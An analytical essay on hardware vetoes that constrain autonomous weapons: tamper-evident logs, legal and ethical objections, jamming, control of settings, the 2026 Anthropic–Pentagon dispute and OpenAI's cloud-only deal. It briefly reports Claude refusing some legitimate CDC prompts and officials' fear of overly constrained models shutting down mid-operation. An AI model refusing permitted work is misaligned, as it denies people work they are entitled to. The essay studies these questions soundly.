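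### What a veto's log can prove

A hardware veto can record each decision. For the attack on the lorry, a good log would show that a particular officer's key signed an authorisation at 09:12 for up to four attacks before noon. It would also show that the AI requested its third attack at 10:47, that the drone was inside the permitted area, and which version of the AI was running.

Such a log would help with every route to responsibility, but in each case it would leave an important question open.

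| Route | What the log could establish | What investigators would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whose key approved the attack, when, and for which targets | Whether that person used the key and understood what they were approving |
| Commander | Who set the limits and who overrode a warning | What the commander knew about earlier errors |
| Manufacturer | Which software ran and what label it gave the lorry | Why it gave that label and whether a safer design was available |
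| State | That its forces authorised the attack | Whether they did everything feasible to verify the target |

Tapes from the Vincennes contradicted the first official claims that Flight 655 was diving. Without them, investigators would have had to rely mainly on the memories of a frightened crew. But the tapes could not show why crew members believed the aircraft was a fighter.

The message from the Kunduz gunship had a similar limit as evidence. It proved that headquarters had received the hospital's coordinates before the attack, but not that anyone had compared them with the no-strike list, and nobody had noticed the match. A circuit loaded with the list could have made that comparison automatically and blocked the gun. At Minab, the same circuit would have needed a list that correctly identified the school. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that people in the department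 knew its no-strike lists were out of date.

A log can also make a careless approval look like a considered one. If it contains only signatures and the gate's conditions, an officer who checked live video for ten minutes leaves the same entry as one who glanced at the label. If officers also had to sign a statement about the expected civilian harm, the manufacturer or a senior commander could use that signature in court to shift blame onto the officer who signed.

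A log of saved images and review times would reveal some of these differences, but officers who know investigators will check the times may learn to wait 90 seconds before approving a target. The log is more useful alongside the results of planted-error tests, staffing records and messages from superiors. If these other records show an officer had 50 targets to approve in an hour, investigators have reason to question the person who set the workload.

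Dismissed warnings may be better evidence than approvals. If a commander dismisses a notice that the images of a building are seven years old, the log helps prove that the commander knew of a risk, which is close to what a prosecutor needs to prove recklessness. The evidence is weaker if the system shows the same warning for almost every target, because the commander can plausibly say that it had become meaningless. The log should therefore record how often each warning appears, who dismissed it and the reason they gave.

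The log also has to survive the attack. A loitering munition destroys its own memory when it explodes, so it should transmit its record beforehand. If jamming prevents this, the officer's console will still hold the authorisation, but investigators may never see the last image from the munition's camera or learn what label the AI gave it.

Finally, the unit that carried out the strike should not be able to rewrite the record. Engineers can give each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

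fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

H is a function whose result changes completely if even one character of its input changes. Altering an old entry therefore breaks the match with every later fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the system should regularly send the latest one to an independent body. That body could later detect a change without having seen any secret information. It would still need the legal power to obtain the log, because an intact record does not help investigators if the military withholds it.

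## Deciding whether a technical gate can stand in for human judgement

A complete log helps investigators only after people have died, but someone has to judge before a strike whether it would be lawful and whether to carry it out at all. Several critics argue that no device can take over that judgement, however reliably it works. Their opponents reply that people often judge badly in battle, and that some of their decisions could be made earlier, in calmer conditions. A hardware veto is unusual in this debate because it can only forbid attacks, so some objections to machines that choose whom to kill apply to it much less than others do.

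### Judging surrender and proportionality

According to the legal objection, an attack's lawfulness depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance. A fixed condition can test only for circumstances its designer listed. If both claims are true, no set of fixed conditions can decide whether an attack is lawful.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) supports the first claim with examples. States have never agreed on a single way to surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier bending to lay down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Motive can also matter, since a civilian who steals weapons from a base for personal gain keeps the law's protection, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so.

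An attack can become disproportionate because of a change far from the target that no sensor on the munition could detect. Suppose an air force sends munitions against several radars, one of them beside an apartment block, to clear the way for bombers at noon. The ICRC accepts that a commander may then count what destroying each radar contributes to the wider attack on the enemy's air defences. If the air force cancels the bombers at eleven, destroying the radar beside the apartment block achieves much less, and the expected harm to the residents may now be excessive.

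One reply is that commanders can choose situations in which these questions hardly arise, such as defending a ship against missiles over empty sea. The ICRC accepts much of this, and says that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. But since users cannot know exactly what will trigger a strike, it wants them to make sure beforehand that every possible strike, throughout the area and period of use, would be lawful.

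A hardware veto reduces the number of situations a commander must foresee. If a munition could find a radar at any of 12 sites during any of six half-hour periods, the commander must foresee 72 situations. A veto that confines the munition to three sites and one half-hour period reduces that number to three, and the commander's staff could study recent images of each site.

Software may learn to understand context, but that is a defence of the AI, not of the veto. A gate that could recognise a hesitant surrender would need a learned model, and would then be too complex to check completely. The legal objection to a veto therefore holds wherever people may be present, but is weak where a commander has reliably kept them out.

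The ICRC also concludes that a technical feature, such as a self-deactivation mechanism, does not in itself fulfil users' duty to take all feasible precautions. Nor do instructions issued before an attack, because people must still do what they can to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Technical features do matter when a commander is choosing between weapons, and the duty may favour one that allows quick intervention, or one without any autonomy. If a commander could have used a missile with a camera and an operator who would have noticed the apartment block, the veto on an autonomous munition does not excuse choosing that munition instead.

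### The freedom to hold back

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the Israeli law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow the law better than soldiers do, but they still object to these weapons. They start from the fact that the law permits attacks on enemy soldiers but never requires them, so a soldier may always decide not to shoot.

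Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell held his fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature rather than a "Fascist". A weapon instructed to attack every lawful target would have fired.

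Shany and Shereshevsky rest their case on choice itself rather than compassion, because the argument from compassion has a well-known weakness. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller points out that anyone who counts the soldiers who show mercy must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. A person can decide not to shoot, whether out of pity, on a whim or for no clear reason, and the person in the gunsight can hope for that. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this open future as part of human dignity. They also fear that autonomous weapons would replace selective force with all the force the law allows, against every lawful target, all the time.

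The value of this restraint depends partly on how often soldiers show it, and the article gives anecdotes but no rate. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. Mercy is also less likely in much of modern war than it was in his trench. An artillery crew can refuse to fire, but it cannot pity a particular man it cannot see.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, that could outweigh the loss of choice. They also concede that their argument would weaken if engineers built machines that sometimes held back from lawful attacks, although that restraint would itself follow a program. They see few signs that states plan to build such machines.

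Most of the veto's five firing conditions have nothing to do with this kind of restraint. Orwell's runner would have been inside the permitted area during the permitted time. The authorisation condition can preserve the choice not to fire if it requires a new approval for each target. A stop signal also preserves it while the radio link works, since Shany and Shereshevsky count a human on the loop as exercising control. An officer who signs a three-hour authorisation and cannot withdraw it has no choice left after the launch.

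Their standard is easy to meet in another respect. They argue that officers who approve an AI's suggestions still have a choice, even under strong pressure to agree, because the officers can formally refuse. By that reasoning, a 20-second approval preserves human agency. But an officer with 20 seconds may be free to refuse and have no time to find a reason to, so an assessor should not treat this test as a complete account of human judgement.

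### Death by a process that cannot understand it

The philosopher Peter Asaro objects to machine decisions even when they are correct. In a sentence that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he wrote, "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." He holds that human judgement is part of what makes a decision just, so a machine's decision lacks part of what justice requires even when a human would have reached the same answer. Other writers argue that a weapon that kills on the basis of a software decision treats its victim as an object, because software cannot understand the value of a life.

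Many institutions share this view. In a news release, the ICRC said that machines, as inanimate objects, will never embody human conscience or ethical values. UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned, on moral grounds, machines that take a life without human control and judgement (Al-Monitor, 2026). In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit scholastic and humanitarian worker, takes up Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI. Owuamanam also worries that automated force will be unfair because it will fall hardest on the people least able to build or resist it.

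Critics of the dignity argument reply that people still make the decision, but earlier. Shany and Shereshevsky say it is unclear how programmers' and commanders' decision to direct a weapon at lawful targets differs morally from a soldier's decision on the battlefield. Autonomous weapons lack understanding, but so do artillery shells. Civilians near the fighting might also prefer an accurate machine to an exhausted, frightened soldier.

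A death is not undignified merely because an unthinking object caused it, but it still matters whether anyone considered the victim. Artillery and autonomous drones differ greatly in this respect, though only in degree. An artillery crew has a reason to fire at a certain place at a certain time. If a drone searches for human figures and attacks someone two hours after launch, perhaps nobody had any reason to think that this person would be there.

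A hardware veto does not reduce the worry about dignity, because it adds another process that lacks understanding. If an officer has looked at the person and approved the attack, a human has made the decision, and the circuit only blocks the attack until that approval is given. That should satisfy most people who hold the dignity view, but approval based only on a score or a name on a list probably would not.

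The argument is also much stronger for some targets than for others. It hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) suggested that concerns about dignity, the loss of human agency and the spreading of moral responsibility might rule out weapons that target people and, depending on the danger to human life, might even limit weapons that target objects. A munition that searches for tanks falls in between, since it may kill the crew.

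### Moral agency inside the system

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that even an officer who approves every target may not be fully exercising moral judgement. She draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral agency, which requires people to see themselves as morally responsible, know enough to foresee the likely results, and reach the decision by a process that is their own, without undue influence.

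Schwarz argues that AI targeting systems make these conditions hard to meet. Under pressure, people use quick, automatic reasoning that ignores doubt and missing evidence, and they tend to treat the machine as an expert. They also cannot see the basis for its conclusions. She describes a neural network that seemed to distinguish wolves from dogs but was responding to the background, because the wolves in its pictures tended to be on snow, and an operator who saw only the label would not have known this. The machine may also work too fast for a person to understand the situation in time to intervene.

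She expects the damage to grow with use because of moral deskilling, which Dobos and colleagues also describe. She writes that killing should remain "a troubling and morally challenging act". Having a human approve the machine's choices does not solve this problem, because the human has already adapted to the machine's pace and its way of representing the world.

Much of Schwarz's argument is about psychology, and the experiments on automation bias gave mixed results. She allows that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome the tendency to defer to it. She also considers meaningful human control useful as a legal concept, because it can secure at least a minimum of human involvement. Her evidence that moral agency becomes harder to exercise within these systems is stronger than her evidence that it becomes impossible.

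A veto could help a little if it were designed to slow the work down, for example by rejecting any new authorisation code entered within ten minutes of the last one. That would give the officer time to think, although no circuit can check that the officer uses the time that way.

But replacing the AI behind the gate could make Schwarz's problem worse. Each replacement gives the officer an unfamiliar system with a new pattern of mistakes, and Schwarz warns that frequent software updates can prevent operators from forming a mental model of how a system behaves.

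Officers may also check less carefully if they believe the gate will catch their errors. The West Point cadets were more easily misled by an adviser described as extensively tested, and telling officers that a weapon has "formally verified" hardware might have a similar effect. An assessor could check for this by running the planted-error test with two groups of officers, only one of which knows about the veto.

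### The case for machines without fear or revenge

The critics tend to compare machines with a thoughtful soldier, but real soldiers are often less thoughtful than that. In *Ethical robots in warfare*, Arkin (2009) argued that engineers could build robots without fear, anger, frustration or a desire for revenge. He expected them "ultimately" (his emphasis) to behave more humanely than people under the same strain. He meant his software governor, which suppresses forbidden attacks, as a step towards this.

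Episcopal Café's *Giving combat drones ethical judgment* reproduces part of a press report on his reasoning. A robot needs no instinct for self-preservation, so it has no reason to lash out in fear. It can also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people accept new information more easily when it agrees with what they already believe. The crew of the Vincennes did something like this when they mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking fighter.

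Arkin also used a 2006 survey by the US Army's surgeon general. In *Ethical Killing Machines*, the Slashdot user ubermiester quotes a New York Times report that fewer than half of the soldiers and marines serving in Iraq said troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The survey is good evidence that keeping a human in the decision does not guarantee a humane decision, although many of those who did not say this may have behaved well.

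Arkin concluded in IEEE Spectrum that if robots could follow the law better than soldiers, and so save civilian lives, "there may even exist a moral imperative" to use them. He saw no fundamental scientific barrier to this, but said it was not a short-term goal for current conflicts.

If robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, it would be hard to justify leaving the decision to a person. But Arkin's early articles offer this as a hypothesis about future robots, without a measured comparison, and a lack of anger does not help a machine recognise a surrender. A robot's obedience is also a danger. A soldier may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a robot will carry it out unless it has a built-in rule against doing so that the commander cannot remove.

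Arkin's comparison supports the case for a veto even if AI does not improve. A gate can restrain angry or mistaken people as well as software, and a circuit loaded with the no-strike list could have restrained people at Kunduz. This is probably the least controversial use of a veto, because people still exercise judgement and the circuit adds a limit to it.

### Regulating through existing law

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman share some of Arkin's hope but focus on how governments should respond to uncertainty. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they reject a ban and propose that codes of conduct evolve gradually from existing legal and ethical principles. They argue that a machine selecting a target does not in itself break the law of armed conflict, and that autonomous weapons might become more discriminating than people for some purposes.

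*Armed Robots*, in The New Republic, also argues on moral grounds that it would be wrong not to seek whatever reduction in the harm of war automation could bring. Nobody knows how large that reduction could be, and the article considers it worse still to ban research before anyone finds out.

This approach suits a veto well. Lawyers could examine a particular gate on a particular weapon and approve it for a ship at sea but reject it for a town, without having to decide whether machines in general may kill. The approach also leaves room for engineering that nobody has thought of yet.

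Its weakness is that it relies on governments to apply old rules strictly to their own new weapons. The ICRC considers legal reviews essential but not sufficient, partly because states disagree about which limits existing law already contains, as they showed in the final week in Geneva. Gradual codes can also come too late. The ICRC notes that some of the most effective weapons bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before armies had fielded the weapons. If governments wait for evidence, it may come from a war, and by then the manufacturers and armies that have invested in the weapons will resist giving them up.

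### Certifying the weapon beforehand

M.L. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks control at the moment of attack is often an illusion. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes a pilot who must reach the release point, watch for enemy missiles and perhaps notice civilians within seconds. Even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react.

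In 1994, American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. Someone on a nearby radar aircraft had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know. One investigation identified 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

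Cummings instead proposes two layers of "meaningful human certification". People first certify the target and the conditions for attacking it. Engineers must then show through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than a person in similar circumstances, even when something unexpected happens. In 2019 she judged that the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. Weapons that relied on machine learning to find moving targets did not, so she wanted people to keep control of those attacks for the time being. She cites an image classifier that could fail to recognise a school bus lying on its side, and vehicles in odd positions are common on a battlefield.

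AI has improved greatly since then, but the standard is still demanding. If soldiers attack wrongly in one of every 100 situations of a certain kind, a weapon's makers would need 299 trials in a row without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that it does better. With a single error, they would need 473 trials. If soldiers are wrong only once in 1,000 situations, the number of error-free trials needed rises to 2,995, the same as for a rocket's flight termination system. The trials also have to resemble the war, and an enemy will change its camouflage and tactics once it learns how the weapon identifies targets.

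A hardware veto does not shorten the work of certifying an autonomous weapon, because certification in Cummings's sense concerns whether the whole weapon attacks the right targets, and that depends on the AI that the veto constrains.

Her first layer can also fail while the second works. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided weapon and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but analysts had worked from faulty maps and the review missed the mistake. The school in Minab, which a Tomahawk apparently struck with great accuracy, may be a more recent case. Certification is therefore more convincing as a check on the weapon's accuracy than on the decision about what to hit. Cummings replies that the line of accountability is at least clear in such cases, but the aftermath of the Minab strike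 gives reason to doubt that.

### Putting the decision in design and planning

Embedded human judgement means that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life. According to Just Security, engineers exercise judgement when they choose training data and design the operator's screen. Commanders exercise it when they test the weapon, set its limits and decide whether to use it. Operators exercise it when they guide the weapon, observe it and end an attack that is going wrong. The article recommends that states specify who exercises judgement, where and when, instead of giving vague assurances.

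The most natural defence of a hardware veto is that each limit in the circuit began as someone's decision, which the circuit preserves when the radio fails or the operator panics. A commander who spends a day studying maps before drawing a perimeter has probably used better judgement than an operator who approves a label in 20 seconds. Critics who look only at the last moment before an attack would give the commander no credit for that work.

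However, people who decide early can use only the information available at the time. Just Security concedes that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings may change, and that no testing can predict every outcome. When judgement is spread over many people, each may also assume that another has considered the risk to civilians. The engineers may leave proportionality to the commander, and the commander may leave it to an operator whose only control is a stop button.

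Judgement embedded in a technical gate is convincing as a supplement to human judgement at the time of attack. It can replace that judgement only where little can change between the last human decision and the strike. Little changes within a few minutes inside a fixed perimeter around empty sea, but the situation on a road full of refugees may change in less than a minute.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

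Some of this dispute is about facts. Researchers could measure how often soldiers attack civilians by mistake or in anger, and how often a particular machine attacks them in the same situations. They could test whether AI recognises surrender, and whether officers who work with it for a year become worse at moral judgement. Arkin, Anderson and Waxman, and Cummings would have to revise their positions if the machines kept failing. Schwarz's warning about lost skills would weaken if experienced operators kept catching the machines' errors.

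Other parts would remain even with perfect data. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters, 900 are with enemy fighters who are lawful targets and 100 are with civilians. Soldiers kill ten of the civilians and spare 45 of the fighters, as Orwell spared the runner. A machine kills only four civilians but attacks every fighter. In the last row of the table, a veto stops the machine after half as many attacks.

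| Who or what attacks | Civilians killed | Fighters killed | Fighters alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 10 | 855 | 45 |
| Machine | 4 | 900 | 0 |
| Machine with a limit of 452 attacks | 2 on average | 450 on average | 450 on average |

Compared with the soldiers, the machine without a limit saves six civilians and kills 45 more fighters. Arkin would probably prefer the machine because it breaks the law less often. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a large enough gain could outweigh the loss of human choice. They do not say how large the gain must be, and no experiment could determine this. Asaro would object to the machine even if it killed no civilians.

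The limit of 452 attacks reduces the killing, which should ease much of the fear that autonomous weapons will use all the force the law allows. But it doesn't resolve the objection about who decides. The 450 fighters who survive do so because the machine ran out of permitted attacks before it reached them, not because a person looked at any of them and chose not to shoot.

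## Keeping the limits in force after the system is deployed

A limit on the number of attacks protects people only until someone raises it. A hardware veto restrains the weapon's AI, but not a person who can change the veto's settings, replace the circuit or order a version of the weapon without one. An enemy can also make the veto such a disadvantage that the army using it wants to remove it.

### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

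In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links of small attack drones, which pilots fly by watching video from an onboard camera. The link often fails just before impact, when the drone is flying low and the jammer may be on the target.

Terminal guidance software is one answer. The pilot marks a target on the screen, the software locks on to that part of the image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. In October 2024 an official at Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology agency, told Reuters that most units had a hit rate of 30 to 50 per cent, and new pilots as low as 10 per cent, and that he expected about 80 per cent with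 AI. By these figures, the software could multiply successful attacks by a factor of between less than two and eight. These are broad estimates, not results of controlled trials, but governments have acted on similar expectations. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with drones hidden in lorries. The service later said that some of the drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along their planned routes and detonated automatically at their designated targets.

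People had still chosen the targets in these cases, so there is a good argument that the drones fall outside the definition in the September 2026 elements. A drone that loses its link before anyone has marked a target and then searches for one itself meets that definition.

A veto that aborts every attack when the link fails would stop many drones from hitting their targets. Suppose jamming cuts off 60 of 100 drones during their final approach, and a drone that completes its approach hits the target 75 per cent of the time. If the veto makes the 60 abort, about 30 drones hit their targets. If it lets them continue, about 75 do, but the pilots can no longer call off those 60 attacks. If pilots would have reason to break off two of every 100 approaches, for example because a civilian car pulls up, about one of the 60 drones will continue an attack that its pilot would have stopped.

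One compromise is an authorisation that expires shortly after the pilot marks a target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so a 20-second authorisation leaves enough time to finish an attack from that distance but very little to look for another target. The veto cannot confirm that the software is still following the marked object, and a tracker can slip from one vehicle to another in smoke. But the drone can travel only about 560 metres before the authorisation expires, which limits how far away the wrong vehicle can be.

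Jamming of satellite navigation causes a separate problem, because a cautiously designed circuit blocks the weapon when it has no usable position. On a heavily jammed front, it might block almost every attack. The drone could work out its position by comparing camera images with a map, but if the AI's own computer does this, the veto depends on the AI again. For short flights, a clock may be enough. If a drone takes off 10 kilometres inside the permitted area and cannot exceed 30 metres a second over the ground, it needs at least 333 seconds to reach the boundary. The circuit therefore needs no signal to establish that the drone is inside the area for the first five and a half minutes.

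Both armies fly some drones that trail a thin optical fibre. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, so the pilot can keep control until impact instead of leaving the drone to abort or continue alone. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break. Still, if a military says that jamming leaves it no alternative to autonomy, an assessor should ask why a fibre would not work for that mission. The assessor should also ask for results from trials under jamming that show separately what the weapon did when it lost its link before the pilot marked a target, when it lost the link afterwards, and when it lost satellite navigation.

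### Who controls the settings

The owner of a lock can defeat it without altering the hardware. Bruce Blair, a launch officer for American Minuteman nuclear missiles in the 1970s, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlock code to eight zeros so that the lock would not delay a launch. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used that code. If Blair was right, the locks worked as designed but could not stop anyone who knew the code was all zeros.

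Commanders sometimes have a good reason to override a safety device. Some naval equipment has a "battle short" switch, which keeps it running in combat when its protective circuits would otherwise shut it down. A veto may need a similar switch, for example in case a sensor fails while missiles are approaching a ship. An assessor should find out who can use the switch and how long the override lasts.

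The permissions could work as follows:

| Change | Who should be able to make it | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the area, shorten the time or withdraw an authorisation | The operator, immediately | Who did it and when |
| Widen the area or extend the time | A commander outside the unit, with legal advice | The old and new limits, and what the commander knew about the added area |
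| Raise the cap on engagements | The same commander | The reason, and the results of the attacks already made |
| Turn the gate off for maintenance | A technician, after removing the explosive or disconnecting the firing circuit | When the gate was off, and the test that followed |
| Bypass the gate in combat | A named senior officer, for a few minutes at a time | Every attack during the bypass |

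Small changes can add up to a large one that nobody approved as a whole. If a commander increases the radius of a circular area by 10 per cent five times, the area grows to about 2.6 times its original size (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). An official who compares each request only with the previous limit might approve all five. The record should therefore show the current limits beside those the lawyers originally reviewed.

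Slow approval can also lead to wide limits. If a unit needs half an hour to get permission for a larger area, and its targets move every ten minutes, its commander will ask for the largest possible area before launch. An assessor can detect this by comparing the permitted area with the area where the attacks took place. If a unit routinely requests 400 square kilometres and makes all its attacks within 15 of them, its perimeter offers little protection.

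Competition also gives a military reasons to loosen its limits. A unit that waits for a signature may lose vehicles to an enemy that doesn't, and officers who review targets under time pressure already have reasons to approve quickly. Commanders notice when a veto lets a target escape, but they are less likely to hear that it prevented a wrong attack. A military that wants to keep its limits has to look for those cases, for example by checking later what a sample of the blocked targets really were.

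If the deputy secretary of defense has waived the senior review of an American weapon, an assessor should ask whether the waiver also permits changes to the veto and, if so, when those changes expire.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to limit how an army uses their products. In 2026 this led to a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

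American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

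The department did not want a company's terms to restrict it more than the law does. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree.

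Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic and in early March formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Congress had created that label to address the risk of an adversary sabotaging military systems.

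Under Secretary Emil Michael also argued for the department that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. She also found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it.

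Two courts reached different results because Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws. On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and she struck down one designation and the wider bans. She also said the department is free to choose its AI supplier. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the secretary had raised the sobering prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making important operations fail. At a hearing in May, he and Judge Neomi Rao had suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of Anthropic were reason enough to exclude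 the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed several earlier panels that sided with the executive. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described differences within the administration in early September.

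Anthropic's restrictions worked nothing like a hardware veto, although Hegseth spoke of "veto power". Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude. If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon, the contract would not have kept the weapon from firing, and Anthropic might never have found out.

A model can also refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A military that dislikes such refusals can ask for a different version or buy another model.

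The department's general worry is reasonable, though Lin found no basis for it in this case. A supplier that kept a remote switch could disable a weapon during a battle, deliberately or by mistake. A fixed gate inside the weapon avoids this danger because the military can know every condition in advance and hold the keys itself. But holding the keys also lets the military loosen the limits, unless someone else in its own government has to agree.

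### OpenAI's cloud-only agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the contract permits "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud and not on edge devices (computers outside the data centre, such as one on a drone), "where there could be a possibility of usage for autonomous lethal weapons". It also runs its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update, and says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines.

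OpenAI presented cloud-only deployment as a technical barrier to its models powering autonomous weapons. In published answers to questions, which the blogger drew337494 quotes in *Perfectly Transparent*, the company also cited the safety software, the contract, and existing law and policy, and wrote that it was "confident that this cannot happen". The blogger replies that Directive 3000.09, to which the contract refers, does not forbid autonomous weapons. In an internal memo later published by the press, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". According to ExecutiveGov, OpenAI said that it did not believe the government should designate Anthropic a risk.

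Another dispute over the terms followed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) published a contract document in which the department sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept, the news site Biddle writes for, had obtained the document through a lawsuit that asked only for final contracts. OpenAI says it was an early draft, and that the department agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. The document is good evidence that the department wanted minimal refusals, but not that OpenAI agreed to them.

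Cloud-only deployment would prevent one important use, guiding a drone through the last few hundred metres of an attack after its link is jammed, because the drone could not reach OpenAI's model. But a drone with a working link could send images to the cloud and receive a target in return. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would travel only 14 metres while waiting half a second for the answer, which hardly matters when the target is a parked launcher. A cloud model could also list targets before launch for simpler software on the drone to attack without a link. Keeping the model in the cloud does not rule out these uses, though OpenAI's classifiers and staff might notice them.

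| | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's cloud-only deployment | Hardware veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it physically stop a shot? | No | Only if the weapon cannot fire without the model's answer | Yes |
| What happens when the link fails? | Nothing changes | The model is unavailable, but other software may continue | The weapon stops when its authorisation expires |
| Can the supplier see how the military uses it? | No | Yes, according to OpenAI | Only if the military shares the log |
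| Who can loosen it? | The company and the department, by agreement | The company and the department, by agreement | Whoever controls the settings |

An assessor should not count either company's arrangement as a veto. OpenAI's barrier is the more technical of the two, but its classifiers are models trained to detect forbidden uses, not a fixed circuit in the path of the firing current. The department was also free to change suppliers throughout. A weapon's limits should therefore not depend on which company's model it uses.

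### Proving to an opponent that a veto is active

Armies would find it easier to keep their limits if they knew their enemies kept theirs. Arms control depends on the idea that rivals can both gain from a restriction, but neither side wants to be the only one following it.

Nuclear inspectors have often been able to check compliance with a physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, because their warheads were arranged differently. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can partly interpret a neural network's internal workings, but they can't produce evidence that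 experts everywhere would accept.

A veto is much simpler than a neural network, so an inspector could test a sample circuit completely. It is harder to verify that the weapons an army will use match that sample. The inspector may see a drone with a veto that allows one attack within a square kilometre. A week later, its owner could raise the limit to 50 attacks within 1,000 square kilometres without changing the drone's appearance. The owner might also fit a different circuit or keep other drones somewhere the inspector never visits.

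Watching a drone in combat reveals little about whether a person is controlling it, because a drone that attacks by itself can fly the same path as one with a pilot. The explosion usually destroys the electronics. Even if investigators recover a working circuit, they learn only that drone's settings on that day.

Governments also have a legitimate reason to keep the limits secret. An enemy that knew a munition's permitted area and expiry time could move its radars just outside the area or switch them off until that time had passed. An inspector might therefore have to confirm that limits exist without learning what they are.

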